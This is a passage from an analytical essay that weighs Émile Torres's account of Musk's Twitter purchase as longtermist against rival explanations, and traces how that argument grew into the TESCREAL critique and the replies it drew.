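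Musk's statements are weaker evidence of his motive because he made them after paying $44 billion for a company that was losing advertisers, when a grand purpose would have been welcome. Riley's texts show that the complaint about "woke-ism" predated the bid, but the connection between Twitter and Mars appears only in Musk's later statements. His argument also doesn't need longtermist moral theory, since it doesn't involve the number of future people or trading living people's interests for theirs. A conservative who disliked progressive politics and wanted the human race to continue could accept all of it.

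Isaacson also writes that Musk's worry arose partly because his eldest child, Jenna, had transitioned and cut off contact with him. Musk blamed her school. A family estrangement is a more ordinary reason to hate "woke" ideas than a paper about superclusters, although someone with a private grievance can also sincerely believe that it matters to civilisation.

### Other explanations

*Elon Musk bought Twitter to save it from 'falling off a cliff'* (Jones, 2023) summarises Isaacson's own explanation, which is mostly about Musk's temperament. By early 2022 Tesla had become a trillion-dollar company and Musk had about $10 billion to spare from selling shares. Calm makes him uneasy, and Isaacson says he then tries to "manufacture a drama". Musk had posted on Twitter about 19,000 times in a decade. CJR reports that Isaacson calls it an "addictive playground" for him and says owning it would make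 him "king of the school yard".

This account explains the timing, which longtermism cannot. Musk had worried about human extinction for twenty years, but in early 2022 he had spare billions and free time. It also explains how he went from buying shares to buying the company. He met Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, and liked him, but decided he was too nice for a job that needed a "fire-breathing dragon". The board was not acting on Musk's ideas about subscriptions and verifying users, so he concluded that a seat on it would be useless. Boredom can't explain why he thought Twitter was worth fixing, and a belief about civilisation might still be part of the reason.

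Robert Zubrin, the president of the Mars Society, told the Deccan Herald that Musk is like a hero in Homer, striving to do great deeds and win "eternal glory". That would explain his interest in saving humanity without making him a utilitarian. Musk seems to care a good deal about who saves the world, which a utilitarian wouldn't.

The most ambitious rival theory comes from the historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff, whose book *Muskism* came out in 2026. In an extract, *Elon Musk vs the woke mind virus*, Slobodian and Tarnoff (2026) point out that Musk paid more than eight times Twitter's 2021 revenue, which made little financial sense. They think he was after "prophylaxis". Twitter had helped Black Lives Matter, Me Too and the American socialist revival, and he wanted to cleanse it of ideas that threatened the hierarchies he believes in. They see this as part of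 a bigger project to fuse people with machines. The New Republic's review of the book dates this "cyborg turn" to the mid-2010s, when Musk came to think that humans should merge with AI to deal with its dangers. On this view, progressive politics was contaminating the network that humans and machines would share.

Slobodian and Tarnoff explain rather well what Musk did with Twitter. He restored hundreds of banned far-right accounts, sold the blue checkmarks that push a user's posts up the page, and had engineers boost his own posts. But people often find uses for a thing after they buy it. Musk told Isaacson that the value of Twitter's data, which he later used to train his AI model Grok, was a side benefit he "realised only after the purchase". So we should be wary of inferring his motive in April 2022 from what X had become by 2025.

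Slobodian and Tarnoff's theory also overlaps with Torres's. Merging with machines is a transhumanist ambition, and Torres puts transhumanism near the centre of longtermism. Slobodian and Tarnoff quote the same remark about civilisation never becoming multiplanetary. They take it as a sign of the cyborg project, but Torres could take it as a sign of longtermism, and the remark alone is not enough to show who is right.

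### Trying to get out

A few weeks after Twitter accepted his offer, Musk was trying to get out of it. In early May he asked his banker to slow down for a few days until Vladimir Putin had given a speech, saying it would make no sense to buy Twitter if the world was heading for a third world war. On 13 May he tweeted that the deal was "temporarily on hold" while he looked into fake accounts. He withdrew on 8 July, Twitter sued, and in October he agreed to pay the original price.

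Musk first publicly explained his decision to complete the purchase in March 2026, at a trial over former shareholders' claims that he had driven down Twitter's stock. *Musk Says Judge's Bias Forced Him to Close Twitter Buyout* (Feeley and Poritz, 2026) reports his testimony that the Delaware judge in Twitter's lawsuit was biased against him and that his lawyers had told him he had no choice. The trial judge, Charles Breyer, told the jury to disregard what Musk had said about his lawyers' advice, because of a rule against that kind of evidence. The testimony is still useful as evidence about motive, because Musk did not claim that he completed the purchase for civilisation's sake.

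The jury found Musk liable for misleading investors with two tweets, but not for a podcast remark or for scheming to defraud them, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Elon Musk misled investors during Twitter purchase* (2026). In July 2026 Breyer upheld the verdict on the 13 May tweet but cleared Musk over the other, which had not moved the share price. Breyer wrote that a jury could conclude that Musk wanted to get out of the deal and "used bots as a pretext to do so", according to Claims Journal's *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026). That November, Musk asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rest of the verdict, as Reuters reported in *Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud verdict* (2026).

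The shareholders' lawyers argued that Musk wanted out of the deal because Tesla's stock had fallen and Twitter had become too expensive for him. If so, rescuing Twitter cannot have been as important to him as Torres's account suggests, since someone who thinks the fate of trillions of people depends on a purchase does not usually balk at the price. A longtermist might reply, correctly, that money saved on Twitter can go to Mars, and Musk may have been thinking of civilisation when he bid in April and changed his mind by July. But he made his most explicit endorsement of longtermism in August, when he called MacAskill's book a close match for his philosophy while still fighting to avoid buying Twitter.

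### Foreign aid

In 2025 Bostrom told the Deccan Herald that his impression was that Musk is "not a follower of any one particular school of thought" and prefers to reach his own conclusions. By then Bostrom had good reason to distance himself from Musk, who had spent the early months of that year cutting the federal budget for President Trump and had joked about feeding USAID, the American foreign aid agency, "into the wood chipper".

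MacAskill objected that longtermism "isn't about ignoring present-day suffering in favor of speculative futures". He added that protecting the future depends on international cooperation, and that Musk was dismantling the institutions that make such cooperation possible. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine inspired effective altruism, said that anyone who was altruistic at all would have paid more attention to what the cuts were doing to hundreds of millions of people.

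At first sight the cuts seem to confirm Torres's warning that a man who thinks mostly about the far future would treat the suffering of the world's poor as a detail. Three years after that warning, Musk was joking as he took away their aid. Max Tegmark, the physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, still said in 2025 that Musk spends his money "on making the long-term future good".

Longtermism would justify cutting aid only if that made the long-term future better, for example by freeing money for work on preventing pandemics. Musk made no such argument and said he was cutting waste and fraud. The Deccan Herald suggests that the cuts make sense from his point of view because SpaceX won $5.9 billion in government contracts two months later, but it gives no evidence that the money for the contracts came from the cuts. If MacAskill is right about international cooperation, the cuts also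 made the future more dangerous, which is a bad result by longtermist standards.

Musk did offer a larger justification when he complained to Rogan that February about federal spending on migrants. He said Western civilisation was suffering from "civilizational suicidal empathy". This fits half of Torres's account, because Musk was treating compassion for living people as a threat to something bigger, and Torres was right to fear what a powerful man might do with that idea. But Musk's concern here was for the West, which he thought its own kindness was destroying. Nationalists have long made that argument without drawing on Bostrom, and the trillions of people who might one day live in space play no part in it.

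## How did the argument grow into the TESCREAL critique?

Eleven weeks after the April essay, Torres wrote about Musk again in Salon's *How Elon Musk sees the future*, published on 17 July 2022. Musk had just announced that he was withdrawing from the Twitter deal, and Torres assumed the purchase had failed. Torres now asked what kind of future Musk wanted for everybody, and in answering soon moved beyond Musk himself. By 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru were arguing that seven related ideologies with roots in eugenics drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can.

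### Musk as a "Bostromian longtermist"

In July Torres cited the April essay and sharpened its claim, arguing that Musk's decisions make the most sense if he is a "Bostromian longtermist". One new piece of evidence was a TED interview in which Musk said his driving philosophy was "to expand the scope and scale of consciousness", biological and digital. That sounds like Bostrom, but Musk wanted more consciousness so that we could understand the universe better, whereas a total utilitarian wants more minds because they would be happy.

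Torres spends much of the essay on the moral theory in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", and objects that it treats people as "containers" for value. If only the total amount of happiness matters, a person matters only for the happiness they contain, and replacing them with someone equally happy loses nothing. Torres thinks people are ends in themselves, as do many philosophers who reject utilitarianism.

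It is less clear that Bostrom disagrees. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Torres's 2021 essays, says that Bostrom is not even a consequentialist and was exploring what follows from utilitarianism. It also objects that Torres cut the words "for standard utilitarians" from the start of one of Bostrom's sentences. Torres included those words in July, but still named the view after Bostrom.

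In the July essay, Torres also calls Musk a transhumanist, because he hopes to "jump-start the next stage of human evolution" with brain implants. Torres had quoted the same phrase in April without using the word "transhumanist." The label seems fair, since Musk is talking about going beyond present human limits.

The charge of eugenics is new too, and much weaker as applied to Musk. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually talented people will have more children until an advanced society can no longer sustain itself. Torres connects this with a tweet of 24 May 2022 in which Musk said that richer people have fewer children. Torres admits that Musk has never used phrases like "less desirable people", and a person can notice that the rich have fewer children without thinking that wealth is a sign of good genes.

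Torres also overstates Bostrom's worry, claiming that we should worry "just as much" about dysgenic pressures as about nuclear war. In the passage Torres quotes, Bostrom says only that dysgenic decline is possible over a long period, and he adds that genetic engineering will soon offer parents a way round it. Still, an early eugenicist would have recognised the worry, and it appears in one of the field's founding papers.

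### From Musk to MacAskill

MacAskill's new book made longtermism briefly famous in August 2022, with a profile in The New Yorker and an opinion piece in The New York Times. Torres (2022) responded on 20 August with *Understanding "longtermism"*, an essay about the whole movement. It defines longtermism as a "quasi-religious worldview" influenced by transhumanism and utilitarian ethics, and its subtitle calls it an ideology "fueled by eugenics and capitalism". Torres had moved from a suspicion about one man's tweets to a charge against longtermism itself within five weeks.

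*Thoughts on Emile P. Torres' new article*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described many of the quotations as cherry-picked but said somebody should put the criticisms in their strongest form and consider them. In September, Torres (2022) turned to the movement's marketing and public relations in *Selling "longtermism"*.

### Seven names

Gebru once co-led Google's ethical AI team and later founded the research institute DAIR. She and Torres explained the origin of the acronym at a 2023 event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* They had been writing a paper about the ideas behind AGI and kept having to stop and list people's affiliations. Bostrom, for instance, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, worked closely with a leading cosmist, had ties to the rationalists and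 effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. They used the acronym to avoid repeating such a list for each person.

Bostrom fits all seven letters, which makes him a good reason to invent the word but a poor guide to everybody else it covers.

Torres had written about much of this in April, though mostly without the names:

| Part of the acronym | Torres's explanation at the event | In the April essay |
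|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Using technology to enhance humans radically | Not named, but Musk's brain implants appear |
| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s | Absent |
| Singularitarianism | Transhumanism focused on an AI that rapidly improves itself | Not named, but superintelligent machines appear as a risk |
| Cosmism | Settling space and re-engineering the universe | Not named, but space settlement is a main theme |
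| Rationalism | Learning to think as rationally as possible | Named as a community where longtermism is popular |
| Effective altruism | Trying to do the most good possible | Named, with $46.1 billion in committed funding |
| Longtermism | Judging actions almost entirely by their far-future effects | The main subject |

The July essay grew directly out of the April one, as Torres wrote in it. The link to TESCREAL is looser. At the event, Torres traced the acronym to the paper with Gebru. Gebru described her own interest as mainly "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement". More than ten years earlier, someone back from an effective altruism conference had told her that even a tiny chance of a murderous AI outweighed everything else, because so many future people were at stake. She thought this was ridiculous, but the people who believed it were then on the fringe of her field and she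 could avoid them. By 2023 she thought they were funding and running much of the field.

### From Twitter to AGI

First Monday published the paper in April 2024 in a special issue on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, reports the editors' view that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own mainstream publications. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the paper examines how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and traces much of the motivation for that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century.

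Torres divides that tradition into two waves. First-wave eugenicists tried to change the population by influencing who had children. The second wave began with genetic engineering in the 1970s, and its supporters hope to alter people directly. Transhumanism connects the two. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society, and a modern movement took up the name in the late 1980s, according to Globaia, which has published a simplified version of the paper's data. Gebru and Torres argue that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes survive among the people building AGI. They also argue that these developers' systems harm marginalised groups, and that the developers' talk of "safety" helps them avoid accountability.

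Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Engineers can check a program that reads X-rays against known diagnoses, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. This argument does not depend on the history, and a reader who accepts the whole history could still think AGI can be tested.

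At the event, Torres repeated the April essay's comparison of 10^58 future people with those alive today, this time the 1.3 billion who live in poverty. Gebru applied the same reasoning to Musk, who had faced a large racial discrimination case over his treatment of workers. She said that under longtermism this is a small concern for him compared with saving humanity.

She also offered a simpler explanation of Musk's conduct. She said that whenever he cannot control a company that is trying to build AGI, he warns of an apocalypse and then starts his own company. This explains his behaviour towards AI companies rather well, but it does so in terms of power, and it would apply equally to a man who had never thought about future people.

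### Does the label merge people who disagree?

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attacked the label in a 2023 article, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They share some of the complaints about Silicon Valley's elites, but argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. They were still objecting to the acronym in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?*

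Brennan is more sympathetic in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with links to effective altruism. The essay grants that the label describes something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. But both assume that the future will soon become very strange and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan also says that Torres tends to write as if anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

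Gebru defends the grouping by saying that these people "all go to the same conferences" and take part in one another's movements. Torres concedes that a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist need not be a utilitarian. Globaia adds that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these ideas. These points support a reasonable claim about ideas that circulate in one social world, but they are weak evidence of what any particular member believes. Andreessen seems not to have minded the label, since according to Truthdig his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while.

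The April essay has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because Torres infers Musk's moral theory partly from his donations and advisory board seats.

### Does the history prove anything?

A belief can have disreputable origins and still be true. Gebru says that twentieth-century eugenicists "also wanted to do the most good possible", but so did the people who ended smallpox. The history matters more if the old attitudes have survived, and Gebru and Torres have some evidence that they have. Torres says, for example, that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, a writer notorious for his claims about race and intelligence. That is a reason to distrust those longtermists on related subjects, but it does not show that a programmer who works on AGI, or an effective altruist who buys bednets, has inherited those attitudes.

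Torres and defenders of "liberal eugenics" also disagree about what counts as eugenics. The defenders think that leaving the choice to parents removes what was wrong with the old kind. Torres replies that such a programme would restrict freedom in practice. That is a prediction about how societies would behave, and tracing the history of the ideas can't settle it.

Arguments from ancestry can be made against anyone, including the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, another forum post, traces their rhetoric to early twentieth-century arguments about determinism and Christian ideas of the millennium. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said that it leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which does not address the missing strands.

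The objection about eugenics does not apply to the April essay, which never mentions it. But Torres does argue by association there, by calling Peter Thiel the rationalists' most prominent member.

### Why do some want AI slowed and others want it sped up?

Torres argues that the "doomers" and the "accelerationists" want nearly the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. In Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, Ethan Zuckerman uses the label to explain the dispute and also places both camps within TESCREAL.

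This answer explains less than it seems to, because "Astronomical Waste" argues that one extra percentage point of safety is worth millions of years of delay. An accelerationist who accepted that reasoning and put the risk at only 1% should still be happy to wait a few decades if waiting would make AGI safer. So accelerationists must either doubt that delay would help or care about something else. Andreessen, in Brennan's summary, blames those who want delay for the deaths of starving people and sick children whom AI could have helped, which is not an argument that puts the far future first.

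Recent papers have not resolved this difficulty. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which adopts Gebru and Torres's account, argues that the threat of apocalypse drives members of the group to try to develop AGI first. This may be true of some founders of AI companies, but Yudkowsky wants nobody to build AGI. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) more cautiously says that longtermism can either motivate criticism of AGI or make pursuing it seem necessary.

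The April essay has the same problem. If longtermism can support either a pause or a race, it can presumably support either buying Twitter or leaving it alone, in which case it does little to explain why Musk decided to buy.

### Thought experiments and priorities

Brennan's other main complaint is that Torres treats thought experiments as policies. At the event, Torres cited Yudkowsky's claim that it is better for one person to suffer fifty years of torture than for an unimaginably large number of people to get a speck in the eye. Brennan says that philosophers discuss such cases to find where their principles fail, and that people who worry about AI mostly expect it within decades, so they are not relying on tiny probabilities. The same complaint applies to the April essay, where Torres moves directly from a minute fraction of 10^58 people to "present-day social policy".

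Brennan goes too far in saying that Torres and longtermists disagree only about facts when they rank climate change against AI, and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about which disaster to work on, because they disagree about whether future lives count. If only people alive now count, a disaster that kills all eight billion people is eight times as bad as one that kills a billion. If the larger disaster also prevents 10^14 future lives, and those lives count too, it is about 100,000 times as bad.

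### How did people receive the April essay?

There seems to be no published reply to the April essay alone. A search for its exact title finds none, and the longer replies address Torres's other work. Podcasters took more interest in Torres's wider case. Tech Won't Save Us interviewed Torres, and the notes to Dave Troy Presents' *Against Longtermism with Émile Torres* (2022) list Musk among the wealthy people who have adopted longtermism. *Musk says destroying Twitter was necessary*, a later forum post, used Musk's own words to connect longtermism with Twitter and asked whether effective altruists should disown him.

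Criticism of longtermism soon spread in the press. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a response to MacAskill's book, called longtermism a small, well-funded and "stealthily influential" movement. The acronym TESCREAL then gave critics a convenient name for a larger target. The novelist Charles Stross used it in Scientific American to criticize technology billionaires, and Morris, in *What is TESCREALism?*, called the First Monday paper an "invaluable map".

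In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) is dissatisfied with the attention to billionaires. She describes a common story in which longtermists flatter rich donors' fantasies of saving the world and don't ask where the money came from. She calls this story "correct as far as it goes" but "desperately incomplete", and calls Bankman-Fried's suspected fraud "a sideshow". She cites Torres's 2021 Aeon essay, not the April Salon essay, and thanks Torres for helpful correspondence.

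Crary faults the longtermists' method. She argues that because they try to add up well-being from no particular standpoint, they cannot see injustices that can be understood only through their history. In her view, they then prefer remedies that leave the existing economy alone, which is why they appeal to the rich. Crary mentions the racist statements of some longtermists but says her objections do not rest on them, so her argument avoids the main weakness of the case from eugenics.

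Crary's argument also has a weakness: she shows that longtermists have neglected the history of injustice more convincingly than she shows that they are incapable of studying it. An effective altruist would have to study that history to find out how much good a programme of reparations would do, and nothing in the idea of adding up well-being rules this out. Her criticism still applies to the April essay. Torres says there that longtermism appeals to the rich because it "tells them exactly what they want to hear", but most of the essay is about one rich man. If Crary is right, longtermism would be just as objectionable without Musk's interest in it.
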